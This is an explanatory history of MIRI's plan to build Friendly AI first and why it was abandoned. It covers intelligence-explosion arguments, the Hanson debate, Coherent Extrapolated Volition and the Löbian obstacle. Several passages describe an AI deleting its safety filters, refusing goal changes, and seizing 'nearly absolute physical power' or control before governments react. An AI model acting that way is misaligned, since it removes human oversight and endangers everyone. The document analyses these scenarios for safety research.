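# Why MIRI gave up on building aligned AGI first

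## What is MIRI, and what did it mean to build Friendly AI first?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of AI smarter than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded it in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. They used "Singularity" to mean the creation of a smarter-than-human mind. The institute took its present name in January 2013. For many years its leaders hoped the first smarter-than-human mind would be designed to be safe from the start, by their own team if necessary. They have since dropped that plan and now argue for an international halt to the development of smarter-than-human AI.

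Yudkowsky, a writer and AI theorist born in 1979, supplied the founding ideas and remains the institute's best-known thinker. Brian Atkins provided the first funding. Luke Muehlhauser was executive director from November 2011 to 2015, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an online chronology. Nate Soares succeeded him and is now president. Malo Bourgon, the chief executive since 2023, wrote the institute's fullest short account of its own past, the *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (MIRI, 2024).

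### The basic ideas

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a human can, including tasks nobody prepared it for. The IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997 was not an AGI, because it could only play chess. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at practically every intellectual task. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* takes this definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and concedes that words like "practically" leave it vague.

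The statistician I. J. Good described in 1965 how machines might come to far exceed human intelligence. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that outdid people at every such task would also be better at designing machines. It could design a machine better than itself, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky adopted the phrase and the argument, and planned to start the process with a "seed AI", a program that begins below human level but can redesign itself.

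In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) describe two opposing effects on how fast an AI could improve itself. Every improvement makes the AI better at finding the next one, but the easiest improvements get used up early. They expected the first effect to be stronger. If software is the bottleneck, then by the time somebody writes the right software, there may be enough hardware to run many fast copies of it. They also saw no reason to think that human intelligence is near a ceiling, since humans are only the first species able to build a technological civilisation, and possibly the least intelligent that could. These arguments rest on plausibility rather than measurement, and they acknowledged that the rate is hard to estimate.

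The FAQ borrows a working definition of intelligence from the AI researcher Shane Legg: the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. This definition doesn't specify the goals, so knowing that a machine is superintelligent doesn't tell us what it would do. Suppose that programmers give a superintelligence the goal of maximising human happiness. They want a flourishing world, but that is hard to build and harder to maintain, because people's wants are many and subtle. It may be easier to rewire human brains so that people are happiest sitting quietly in jars. A machine that could do this, and whose only goal was to maximise happiness, would have no reason to do anything else. It would have carried out its instructions skilfully and without error, and the disaster would come from the difference between what the programmers wrote and what they meant.

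Alignment is the problem of closing that gap by making a powerful AI pursue the goals its makers intend. The institute first called it "the Friendly AI problem". A Friendly AI was to be a superintelligence designed to be good for humanity and to stay that way. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), the institute's introductory article, defined the term by an AI's actions, which should on the whole benefit people. By 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues were defining it by motives instead, and had added the requirement that these be "reliably stable under self-improvement". Stability mattered because an AI might rewrite its own code a million times during an intelligence explosion, and a good goal would be of little use if it were lost along the way.

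For the same reason, the institute's researchers did not trust safety rules added afterwards. If a machine pursuing a harmful goal is given a filter that blocks harmful actions, the filter becomes an obstacle to that goal, and the machine is better at removing obstacles than people are at making them. It could delete the filter from its source code or build a second machine without one. The FAQ concludes that such constraints are nearly certain to fail. Friendliness would therefore have to be part of the machine's goals from the beginning.

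### From speed to safety, 2000–2003

The institute's founders initially wanted smarter-than-human AI as soon as possible, without any of these worries. They assumed that a more intelligent being would also be more moral. In a November 1996 email headed *Sites*, Yudkowsky, then 17, announced a web page with an "Interim Meaning of Life": "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) proposed a nonprofit "Singularity Institute", an open-source AI project with volunteers around the world, and a seed AI by 2010 or, preferably, by 2005. Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale, was the technology most likely to wipe out the human race, and wanted a superintelligence in place before anyone could use it in a war. The plan was therefore a race from the start, though against nanotechnology and not yet against other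 AIs. Once the institute existed, Yudkowsky wrote in a note added to the document that a private research team would now build the seed AI, with the open-source project as a fallback.

Why did speed look harmless? Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, reconstructs the argument that had seemed to prove it in 1997. Either life has a meaning, so that some outcomes really are better than others, or it has none. Call the probability that it has one *p*, and call the advantage of building a superintelligence in that case *D*. If life has no meaning, every outcome is worth zero and building gains or loses nothing. The expected advantage of building is then

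*p* × *D* + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p* × *D*,

and the meaningless case drops out of the decision. As for *D*, people had argued about the meaning of life for millennia without success, so it would take a superintelligence to find the answer. Having found it, the superintelligence would act on it. Anyone who predicted that it would kill everybody was either saying that killing everybody was right, or saying that nothing was right, in which case there could be no objection to building it.

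The weak point is the assumption that a mind that finds the answer will act on it. The young Yudkowsky took "right" to mean something that compels any mind that understands it. But the happiness machine could understand that people do not want to live in jars and still disregard that fact, because its goal would give their wishes no weight.

Yudkowsky's own doubt, however, began with the case where life is meaningless. According to *That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008), he realized in 2000 that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even in that case. Brian Atkins, who was funding the institute, would presumably be one of them. This seemed a minor flaw in an otherwise finished theory, worth fixing out of perfectionism and fairness to a donor. But fixing it meant working out how to write a morality into a machine, which Yudkowsky had never tried to do in technical detail.

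At first, the idea of Friendly AI changed the institute's plans very little. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) was the first book-length treatment of the subject, but he still saw Friendly AI as a contingency plan in case superintelligences did not become good on their own, which he thought unlikely. When the institute gained tax-exempt status in April 2001, his announcement, which appears in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, still gave its long-term purpose as building the seed AI that "becomes the first transhuman Artificial Intelligence". In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* (2008), Yudkowsky harshly criticized himself for dropping the assumption that AI could not be dangerous while keeping the strategy that rested on it, which was to start coding as soon as there was enough money.

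Yudkowsky's thinking changed in 2002. *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008) traces the change to a piece of unfinished science fiction about a physical effect that forces a chosen outcome to happen without any mind directing it. Comparing this device with human intelligence and natural selection led him to the more general idea of an optimisation process, which is anything that squeezes the future into a narrow range of possibilities. On this view, a mind has a model that links possible actions to their results and a function that ranks those results. It steers toward whatever ranks highest, whatever function somebody puts in, and making it more powerful does not make it wiser. Yudkowsky then re-examined the 1997 AI design and concluded that, so far as it was coherent at all, it would have wiped out humanity and filled the reachable universe with general-purpose tools, such as computers with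 no programs to run and stored energy with no use.

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) writes that the practical consequence, in late 2002, was to stop, say "I'm not ready," and write no code until someone knew it was safe to proceed. Bourgon's retrospective dates the institute's change of focus to around 2003.

Most of this story comes from one witness's account six years later, and the witness admits to being unsure of the order of events and even of the years. Documents from the time support the haste of 2000 and the interest in Friendliness by 2001. Bourgon writes that the institute's goal at its founding was acceleration, whereas the tax forms, as Timelines quotes them, give its purpose for 2000 to 2006 as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The two are probably compatible, since in 2000 and 2001 Yudkowsky wanted both and saw no conflict between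 going fast and being careful.

### Why it had to come first

After the reversal there was still a race, but the danger to outrun was now an unsafe superintelligence of the kind Yudkowsky had meant to build.

The argument for building Friendly AI first begins with how fast an intelligence explosion might be. If it is quick, the first AI with humanlike skill at AI research could become superintelligent before researchers and governments had worked out adequate safety measures, and nobody would get a second try.

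The next claim is that such an AI would keep the goals it started with. In Yudkowsky's illustration, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not want people to die and can foresee what he would do after taking it. Similarly, an AI that can predict the effects of changing its own goals will judge the change by its current goals and usually reject it, whether those goals are good or bad.

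A superintelligence that controlled robots and data networks could also take the energy and materials everyone else depends on, even if it had no malice. Yudkowsky and colleagues compare the first self-improving AI to the first molecule that could copy itself, which copied itself poorly but still shaped all later life because it came first. Yudkowsky writes in an introduction on his website that the goals of the first self-improving mind, whatever they are, may determine the whole future of intelligence that began on Earth.

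Together, these claims imply that the order of arrival is decisive. A Friendly AI finished a year after an indifferent one would be too late to change the outcome. If the Friendly AI came first, it could protect people from whatever others built later. Locking up a single dangerous machine could not do this, since other laboratories would soon have their own. The argument depends on the intelligence explosion being fast. In a slow one, many AIs of similar strength would exist side by side, people could correct mistakes as they went, and it would matter much less whose came first.

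The goals of being first and being safe also conflict. Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, called the plan risky in a comment on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He thought solving Friendliness would probably take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a team that insisted on solving it first would probably lose the race. The team might also miss important things by working without a concrete design. Another reader replied that there is no point in arriving sooner at a bad outcome. The essay makes much the same argument, that even the best project in the field can still kill everyone. Both sides have a point, and if Legg was right about the timing and Yudkowsky about the danger, the plan fails whether or not the team insists on solving Friendliness first.

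In 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues considered slowing the other projects down, but thought that a restrictive global treaty would be difficult to enforce because AI promised such large benefits and such an advantage over competitors. The remaining option was to build AI themselves. In 2007, the purpose on the institute's tax forms had already become "To develop safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence", along with support for outside research. The 2013 version put research and advice ahead of construction, but the institute would still build a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane and stable goals "as necessary". Its leaders expected the main obstacle to be a lack of insight rather than hardware, so a small team seemed to have a chance.

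### The phases of MIRI's history

Bourgon's retrospective for MIRI divides the institute's history like this:

- 2000: The founders set out to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible.
- About 2003: The institute shifts its focus to the alignment problem.
- About 2006–2012: It concentrates on building communities and fields of study around existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or its long-term future) and around general problem-solving ability. The "rationality community", people who try to reason better and make fewer systematic errors, is one of them.
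- 2013: Its main work becomes agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal reasoner would decide, handle uncertainty and trust its successors. It also tries to give the young alignment field outside MIRI a good start.
- 2017–2020: It moves its main effort to a new and engineering-heavy set of alignment research directions.
- 2023: It puts policy and public communication ahead of research.

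## Why did the Singularity Institute think a small team could do it?

The Singularity Institute had a handful of staff and little money, and it meant to build a superintelligence before any government or company did. No single document gives the whole argument for thinking this possible. The institute's writings from 2000 to 2012 supply the parts, which fit together roughly like this:

1. Building AGI takes insight more than it takes money or hardware.
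2. Once an AI can improve itself, it will improve fast, and the gains will stay inside the project that built it.
3. The first such AI will therefore decide what happens to everyone.
4. Its builders have to design safety in from the start, because nobody can add it later.
5. So a few exceptional people can beat large institutions, if they understand the problem better.

The conclusion depends on all of the premises above. If AGI requires very expensive hardware, a team with little money can't compete. If AI improves slowly, or if improvements spread between projects, being first matters much less. If safety can be added later, the team could advise the leading project instead of building AGI itself.

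### Insight before hardware

In May 2000, two months before the institute existed, Yudkowsky announced a guide to building a seed AI, telling a mailing list that "The theory of general intelligence has arrived" (Yudkowsky, 2000, *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*). The same confidence was behind that year's switch from an open-source project to a private research team. Yudkowsky explained that a better understanding of seed AI might make it possible to build one "using fewer resources than previously thought".

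Yudkowsky expanded the theory over the next two years. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) describes a mind as a system of many specialised, interdependent processes arranged in five levels: code, sensory modalities (such as vision), concepts, thoughts and deliberation. If a mind works this way, the main obstacle to building one is knowing what the parts are and how they fit together, and a small team with that knowledge could write the program.

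"So You Want to Be a Seed AI Programmer", an essay for would-be recruits, argued that a project can trade depth of theory against time, the number of people, and how clever those people have to be. The institute planned to use a successor to the *Levels* theory, which would save time and require fewer people, but "those few people will have to be brilliant". The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel quotes the essay in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). He also quotes a 2001 forecast that the team's AI would pass human level between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010".

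Yudkowsky wrote in *Creating Friendly AI* that nobody knew how much computing power an AI would need, and that the amount probably depended on how smart the researchers were. He pictured the intelligence needed to create AI as a line that starts far above human level and slowly sinks as computers get faster. Below the line are peaks showing the intelligence of the best AI projects, and AI arrives when the line touches the highest peak. The smartest project would therefore create AI first, provided that differences in talent mattered more than differences in funding.

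This opportunity would not last, however. As the requirements for building an AI kept falling, weaker projects would meet them too, until any good hacker could build one and an AI might even arise by accident. Yudkowsky thought that making the AI friendly would not get easier, because that depended on design and understanding. Faster hardware therefore helped careless builders more than careful ones, and he concluded that the best time to create Friendly AI was shortly after computers first made AI possible.

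A careful team also has extra work to do. Yudkowsky expected a project to spend at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on Friendliness as on the rest of the AI, so skipping it would save a rival very little. The plan depended heavily on this estimate, which rested on the book's untested theory. Legg's 2008 objection implies that the estimate was badly wrong, in which case a careful team would lose to an equally talented careless one.

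Others in the field also thought in terms of small teams. In *What would it take to move rapidly* (2010), Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher with his own design, considered whether fast progress required an "AGI Manhattan Project". He thought a core of around ten of the right people, mostly great AI programmers working full-time, would be enough for reasonably fast progress.

### One project pulls ahead

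In 2001, Yudkowsky compared designing Friendly AI to designing a toll bridge. To be cautious, someone predicting the bridge's revenue should assume that few cars will cross it, while its engineer should assume that many heavy trucks will. Likewise, he argued, designers of Friendly AI should plan for the most powerful AI, one that reaches superintelligence in weeks or hours. He also thought this was the most likely outcome. His default scenario was a single seed AI that would gain, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world". It might, for example, work out how proteins fold, order custom DNA from commercial laboratories, and use the resulting proteins to start building nanotechnology.

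Why so sudden? Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft of the chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, published in 2008, compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose each improvement that an AI makes to itself leads, on average, to *k* further improvements. One initial improvement then produces a total of

1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + …

If each improvement leads to an average of *k* = 0.9994 more, the total is 1/(1 − 0.9994), or about 1,670 improvements, and then the process dies out. If *k* is 1.0006, about the value in the physicist Enrico Fermi's first reactor in 1942, the total has no limit. A very small change could therefore take an AI from barely improving itself to improving without end, and years of disappointing results would not rule this out. The comparison with a reactor shows how a sudden takeoff could happen, but not that *k* would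 stay above 1 once the AI had used up the easy improvements.

Another argument was that a world of many superintelligences would not last. If one project after another created a superintelligence, and each protected its own people behind strong defences, somebody would sooner or later create an aggressor that took everything still undefended, even if most of them were good. Yudkowsky expected that a Friendly AI, if it came first, would prevent this by becoming what he called a "Sysop", a kind of operating system for the Solar System. It would leave people free to live as they liked but make it physically impossible to harm anyone without their consent.

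The economist Robin Hanson, who then shared a blog with Yudkowsky, doubted that one project could pull so far ahead. They debated this in late 2008 and again in person in 2011, and MIRI later collected the exchange in a book. Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which claims to have a set of tools that are good at improving one another. It plans to work on them in private until its costs are so low that it can burst out and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that the company had even a tiny chance. Yudkowsky answered that it would have to be doing something on the order of the invention of animal or human brains. He thought AI would qualify, since it changes the thing that does the inventing.

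Hanson based his wider case on economic history. Farming and industry each made the economy grow much faster, but no single village or factory took over the world, because neighbours copied the new methods or traded with those who had them. Hanson expected AI projects that shared improvements to likewise outgrow those that kept theirs secret. He also thought that a capable mind needs an enormous stock of detailed knowledge, which he called content, and that no small team could supply it.

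Yudkowsky's own picture was the basement. A team much like the AGI projects of the day finds some deep new insights, adds them to what others have published, and builds an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. Garfinkel picks out four reasons that Yudkowsky gave for believing this:

- Human genetic information fits in less than a gigabyte.
- So far as neuroscientists have worked out its principles, the brain does not look very complicated beside a computer operating system.
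- Chimpanzees have mostly the same brain architecture as humans, and there is no branch of science in which they do better. A small change in design seems to have made all the difference.
- Natural selection follows a simple procedure, and it produced the human mind.

He added that it would be hard for AIs with different designs to exchange what they had learnt, so improvements would tend to stay with whoever made them.

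The genome argument limits how long the design of a brain can be, but it is weak evidence about how hard the design is to find or how much a brain must learn before it is useful. A newborn baby has a complete genome and can't do physics. The chimpanzee argument similarly leaves out the thousands of years of other people's discoveries that human scientists draw on, which are content in Hanson's sense. Hanson's precedents have a different weakness, because in all of them human brains of roughly fixed ability did the inventing, and Yudkowsky's point was that AI would end that condition. Garfinkel finds the reasons much too weak for the size of the forecast. Yudkowsky once suggested that economic output could plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude in not much more than a week, once an AI had nanotechnology. Garfinkel's complaint seems fair, because the four reasons make a fast, local takeoff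 conceivable but don't come close to supporting growth that large.

### Why advice or a ban would not do

If nobody can add safety later, a team that understands safety can't make somebody else's AI safe. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) lists some ways to build an AI that wipes out humanity, including trying things until some combination works without knowing why, breeding programs by directed evolution, and relying on ever more computing power. Any of these might produce a self-improving AI, but its makers couldn't choose its goals. On this view, only people who understood how their AI worked could build a Friendly one.

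In 2001 Yudkowsky thought governments could not supply that understanding by law. He expected any regulation to require whatever sounded safest, such as unbreakable rules against harming people, which he thought would not work. Even good rules, he believed, would be impossible to enforce. He compared them to a law requiring programmers to write modular code, meaning code divided into separate parts. Programmers who didn't grasp the idea would write code that only looked modular. He preferred to rely on the tendency of the smartest researchers to have the most advanced projects.

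A ban looked even worse. Most of the world's nations might agree to one, but computers would keep getting cheaper, and AI would come within reach of the countries outside the agreement, then smaller groups, then a lone hacker. Yudkowsky wanted to see the world give up nuclear weapons before he would believe in a worldwide ban on computing technology. The policy at the time was to choose a preferred technology and speed it up. MIRI now campaigns for an international halt, which is one of the larger reversals in its history.

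Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist who wanted AI development to be open and public, found the institute's position puzzling. In *Open Source AI*, he asked who would enforce the constraints if AI had to meet strict ones to avoid disaster and governments did not enforce them. He also asked whether the institute intended to create an AI that "takes control of the world before governments have time to react". In the early 2000s, that was close to what it intended. Yudkowsky defended the plan by saying that the AI would not be taking control on behalf of its programmers.

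### What the AI was to want

MIRI later used the word "Sovereign" for an AI that acts on its own judgement over the long-term future. Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV) is Yudkowsky's proposal for what such an AI should try to do. Very roughly, it should do what humanity would want if people understood the situation better and were more like the people they wish they were, and act only where those wishes agree.

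Yudkowsky starts with a man called Fred, who has to choose between two boxes. Fred wants a diamond, guesses that it is in box A, and asks for box A. The diamond is in box B. Giving Fred what he asked for doesn't really help him. His *decision* is box A, but there is a sense in which he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this second kind of wanting his *volition*. To find it, one imagines a Fred who knows where the diamond is and asks what that Fred would choose. CEV extends this step in several directions:

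- People would know more, as in the case of the diamond.
- They would think faster and better. Somebody planning to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a much simpler way after another week's thought.
- They would be more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve out of hatred but sincerely believes that hatred never justifies killing, and would be horrified by the plan if his hatred faded. The murder is then no part of his volition.
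- They would have grown up further together. The AI should not imagine each person thinking alone in a padded cell, since people change one another's minds, sometimes for the better.

The AI would have to keep track of three ways such predictions can go wrong. *Spread* means that a person's future wishes are unpredictable. *Muddle* means that they contradict one another, as when someone wants a banana only while there isn't one. *Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person today, ranging from wishes they would readily agree with to ones they would find incomprehensible.

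The AI would then look for agreement among all these predicted wishes. A strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Preventing something would take less agreement than bringing something about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. That would be a poor reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake today, but a fairly good reason not to destroy the cheesecakes that exist. If people's wishes turned out too chaotic to predict, the AI should call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

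CEV partly answers Hibbard, because the programmers would not write their own politics into the future and nobody would have to settle moral philosophy before switching the machine on. But the programmers would still choose the starting procedure, including whose minds count and how to weigh them, and no one outside the project would have agreed to any of it. The proposal also does not explain how the AI would make its predictions. In Yudkowsky's words, the AI takes its knowledge of Fred's brain, "does . . . something complicated", and produces an answer. Yudkowsky also held that a human helper should not overrule a friend who has heard the argument and still disagrees, because people are bad at predicting what others would want and too fond of running other people's lives. He exempted the AI from this rule, which is reasonable only if the AI is already known to be trustworthy, and that was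 the problem the team had set out to solve.

Yudkowsky thought the main problem was designing any goal that would not lead an AI to kill everyone by accident, rather than CEV. He warned readers that CEV was dangerously fun to argue about. Keeping a goal fixed while the AI rewrote itself seemed "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint", but the institute's mathematicians later spent years on it.

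### Finding the few

The institute did not yet have the few brilliant researchers it needed. In *Above-Average AI Scientists*, Yudkowsky complained that people saw nothing odd about an AGI researcher who talked about psychic powers or reincarnation, so he was unlikely to hire from the existing field. There were also no trained specialists in Friendly AI. In his 2006 draft, he argued that people who could make progress on it would have to start training full-time years before anyone urgently needed them. He hoped that brilliant young scientists with no track record could get multi-year grants to do this.

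This helps explain why an institute founded to build an AI spent so much time blogging from 2006 to 2012. Yudkowsky wrote hundreds of essays on reasoning, human error and AI, which readers came to call the Sequences. The forum LessWrong, launched in 2009, gave those readers somewhere to meet. The essays taught the habits of thought he believed the work required and attracted people who already had some of them.

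From June 2009 the institute also invited volunteers to visit for between a week and three months, with flights, room and board paid. It now used the small-team argument to recruit, telling applicants in its advertisement *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute* that so few people were working on the problem that "it's actually plausible that you can tip the balance." One participant replied to an earlier advertisement, *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*, that their biggest regret was having lurked for so long before getting in touch.

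An AI-compiled history, which a commenter posted under Wei Dai's essay *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), quotes three core strategies from the institute's 2011 strategic plan: to solve open research problems in Friendly AI theory, to "mobilize additional human capital and other resources", and to improve the organisation itself. By that account, the second strategy covered the LessWrong forum, volunteers, public outreach and the institute's Singularity Summit conference. So the forum and the conference were officially meant to supply people and money for the research.

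By June 2012 the institute was openly working towards a team, which Muehlhauser called a key part of its strategy in *Building toward a Friendly AI team*. He doubted that the institute was obviously the right host, but thought the effort worthwhile either way because it would make the organisation stronger and attract capable, trustworthy people. According to *Reaching young math/compsci talent*, from the same year, the institute would, with enough money, sponsor events such as the International Math Olympiad and arrange for each promising young person to have a "next person" to talk to. It would also publish a list of open problems that would interest mathematicians who didn't care about AI risk.

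Some outsiders doubted that this added up to an exceptional team. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) listed many objections, and Muehlhauser largely accepted those about the institute's past organisational competence. Recruiting people through essays was also slow. Another commenter under Dai's essay recalls reading the Sequences around 2011, studying mathematics at university, and moving to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2015. Four years is not long to train a researcher, but it was slow relative to the 2001 forecast, which had put the finished AI at about 2010.

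### Insight against scale

Developers build today's leading AI systems by training very large neural networks, not by working from a theory of the mind's parts. They use gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small adjustments to a network to reduce its errors on enormous amounts of data. Garfinkel concludes that Hanson, who had stressed computing power and content, came closer to what happened, although Hanson did not foresee this kind of AI either. Garfinkel admits to picking examples that make Yudkowsky look bad, but that hardly matters here, since the importance of computing power and data is plain from any account of the field.

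Yudkowsky had allowed for this outcome. If hardware becomes cheap enough, people can build AI without understanding it, and in 2004 he had named this as one of the ways to wipe out humanity. But the plan wrongly assumed that a deep theory would arrive before brute force made it unnecessary. This mistake damaged the plan more than the fear behind it, because a brilliant team with little money had lost its advantage, while other people were building the kind of poorly understood machines he had warned about.

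MIRI has conceded part of this. According to its 2024 update, some people at the institute found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's language models from 2022 and 2023, more impressive than they had expected. The models made it seem more plausible to them that someone could build a world-destroying AGI with few or no further algorithmic advances. If they are right, a lack of insight no longer holds AGI back. But MIRI's leaders still think that a lack of understanding holds alignment back, and that humanity's present understanding is vastly short of what the job requires.

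Yudkowsky maintains that history has favoured his side of the debate with Hanson. One of his examples is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program with a fairly simple design that became the strongest Go player in the world in 2017 by playing against itself, without studying any human games. That does count against Hanson's view of content, but language models count in its favour because they learn from an immense amount of human writing. The record so far also fits Hanson's view better on whether one project will leave the rest behind, since several companies are close together and quick to copy one another. But Yudkowsky's forecast was about an AI that redesigns itself without human help, so years in which people did most of the designing can't show whether it was right.

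## What was to be proved about a Friendly AI, and how far did the mathematics get?

When MIRI moved to full-time technical research in 2013, it began serious work on how to keep an AI's goals fixed while the AI rewrote itself. The most natural solution conflicted with a theorem of mathematical logic. The research programme, called agent foundations, soon expanded to other questions about how an ideal reasoner would work. By late 2016 it had produced one notable result and several partial ones, and a major funder had reviewed it and was not convinced.

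### What "provable" meant

Critics often accused Yudkowsky of promising a mathematical guarantee that a "provably Friendly" AI would be good for the world. In MIRI's post *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013), Muehlhauser rejects that reading and compares the case with cryptography. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that anyone able to break his encryption system could also factor a certain large number. People called the system "provably secure", but nobody had proved that factoring is hard. The proof also left out some real attacks. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker could break the system much more easily by tricking the user into decrypting a few chosen messages. And proofs can be wrong. A signature scheme published in 2007 as "provably secure" lasted two years before other researchers broke it and found the mistake in its proof.

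A proof of friendliness would have the same weaknesses. It would be about a formal definition of "friendly", and nobody could be certain that the definition captured everything people care about. Muehlhauser thought this definition would be much harder to write than a definition of security, because it involves a lot of philosophy and humans are bad at philosophy. He concluded that an AI with a proof might work and that one without a proof definitely would not. The comparison with security doesn't support the second claim, since plenty of software works without any proof. That claim makes sense only if one already believes that people would get no second try with a self-improving AI.

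Yudkowsky wrote in December 2008 that the only way he saw to create a Friendly AI was to build a mind whose changes to itself were "provably correct or provably noncatastrophic". The proof had to show that each new version of the AI would pursue the same goals as the version that wrote it. Such a proof concerns the machine's internal structure, not what happens in the world when the machine acts. If the original goals were bad, it would show that later versions would keep them.

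Yudkowsky wanted proof, and not just careful testing, because the chain of rewrites might be very long. Suppose that an AI rewrites itself a million times, and that each rewrite independently has a one-in-a-million chance of damaging its goals. The probability that the goals survive is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37.

In a 2005 mailing-list comment that Muehlhauser quotes, Yudkowsky argued that if the axioms are consistent, a formal proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten, because the steps have no independent ways to fail. He took the verification of computer processors as his model. No known program could find such a proof unaided in the age of the universe, but people can choose the intermediate results and let a machine check them. A sufficiently capable AI might do both jobs for its own new code. Muehlhauser added that the proofs might cover only the system's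 top layer of control.

### The Löbian obstacle

A hypothetical AI, A1, takes an action only if it can prove the action safe. Its proofs use a formal theory *T*, a set of axioms and inference rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. A1 is deciding whether to build a smarter successor, A2, which would follow the same safety rule and also use *T* for its proofs.

A1 can't work out in advance everything that A2 will do. If it could, A2 would not be any smarter. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge, who had stressed how hard it is to predict minds cleverer than one's own. So A1 has to argue in general terms:

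1. A2 will take an action only if it has found a proof in *T* that the action is safe.
2. Whatever A2 does, therefore, *T* proves that it is safe.
3. So whatever A2 does is safe.

Getting from the second line to the third takes an extra premise, that if *T* proves something is safe, then it is safe. A1 does all its reasoning in *T*, so *T* itself has to prove that premise.

The formula □φ means "*T* proves φ". A1 needs *T* to prove □φ → φ, where φ is a statement such as "this action is safe". A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 rules this out in nearly every case, because *T* can prove □φ → φ only if it already proves φ.

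The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let *L* be the sentence "If *T* proves *L*, then φ". Logicians have a standard method for constructing such sentences in arithmetic.

1. Suppose that *T* proves □φ → φ.
2. If *T* proves *L*, then *T* also proves that it proves *L*, because a proof is something anyone can check mechanically. Putting this together with *L* gives φ. So if *T* proves *L*, it proves φ, and *T* is strong enough to carry out this argument itself. Hence *T* proves □*L* → □φ.
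3. Combining the first two steps, *T* proves □*L* → φ.
4. But □*L* → φ is just the sentence *L*. So *T* has proved *L*.
5. *T* therefore proves □*L*, and by step 3 it proves φ.

To trust A2 in general, A1 must prove in *T*, for every action A2 might take, that if *T* proves the action is safe, then it is safe. By Löb's theorem, *T* would then prove that every one of those actions is safe, including poisoning the water supply. If φ is "0 = 1", the same argument shows that *T* would prove 0 = 1. A theory that proves all its own proofs are sound is therefore inconsistent, and a proof in it is no evidence that an action is safe.

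A1 could use a stronger theory than A2, but this would work for only a limited number of rewrites. Let *T*₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let *T*₁ be *T*₀ plus the assumption that whatever *T*₀ proves is true, let *T*₂ add the same assumption about *T*₁, and so on. An AI that uses *T*₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses *T*₉₉, which can approve one that uses *T*₉₈. After a hundred rewrites, the AI uses *T*₀, and the sequence has no weaker theory for its successor to use. The first AI could start with a higher theory, but it would have to fix the number of rewrites in advance, and each new version, though meant to be an improvement, would accept fewer arguments than the last.

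Another idea is a special rule that lets A1 build any machine that obeys A1's own rule. This exempts building such machines from the demand for proof but gives no reason why the exemption is safe. It would also prevent the AI from ever moving to a better logic.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds the same obstacle outside MIRI's setting, in the standard logics of knowledge and belief that underlie most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy. These logics become inconsistent once they allow sentences that refer to themselves. The paper offers two replacements that avoid the problem.

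### Ways around it

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described the obstacle in a 2013 paper on "tiling agents", meaning agents that approve successors much like themselves, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. They also gave two ways around it. The first keeps the countdown but replaces the number with a symbol, κ. Trusting a successor still uses up one unit of κ, but because κ's value is unspecified, every generation can use the same theory. The guarantee then holds only for some finite, unstated number of steps. The second uses an endless descending list of theories in which each justifies trust in the next. It relies on a statement that the theories can prove for any particular number but not for all numbers at once.

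These constructions show that a chain of trust can continue indefinitely. They don't explain why a sensible agent would adopt such odd axioms, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff regarded the underlying puzzle as only partly solved. Complete trust also creates a problem. Suppose an agent's only goal is that somebody presses a button at some point. If it fully trusts tomorrow's version of itself to get this done, it can leave the job until tomorrow. If every later version does the same, the button never gets pressed.

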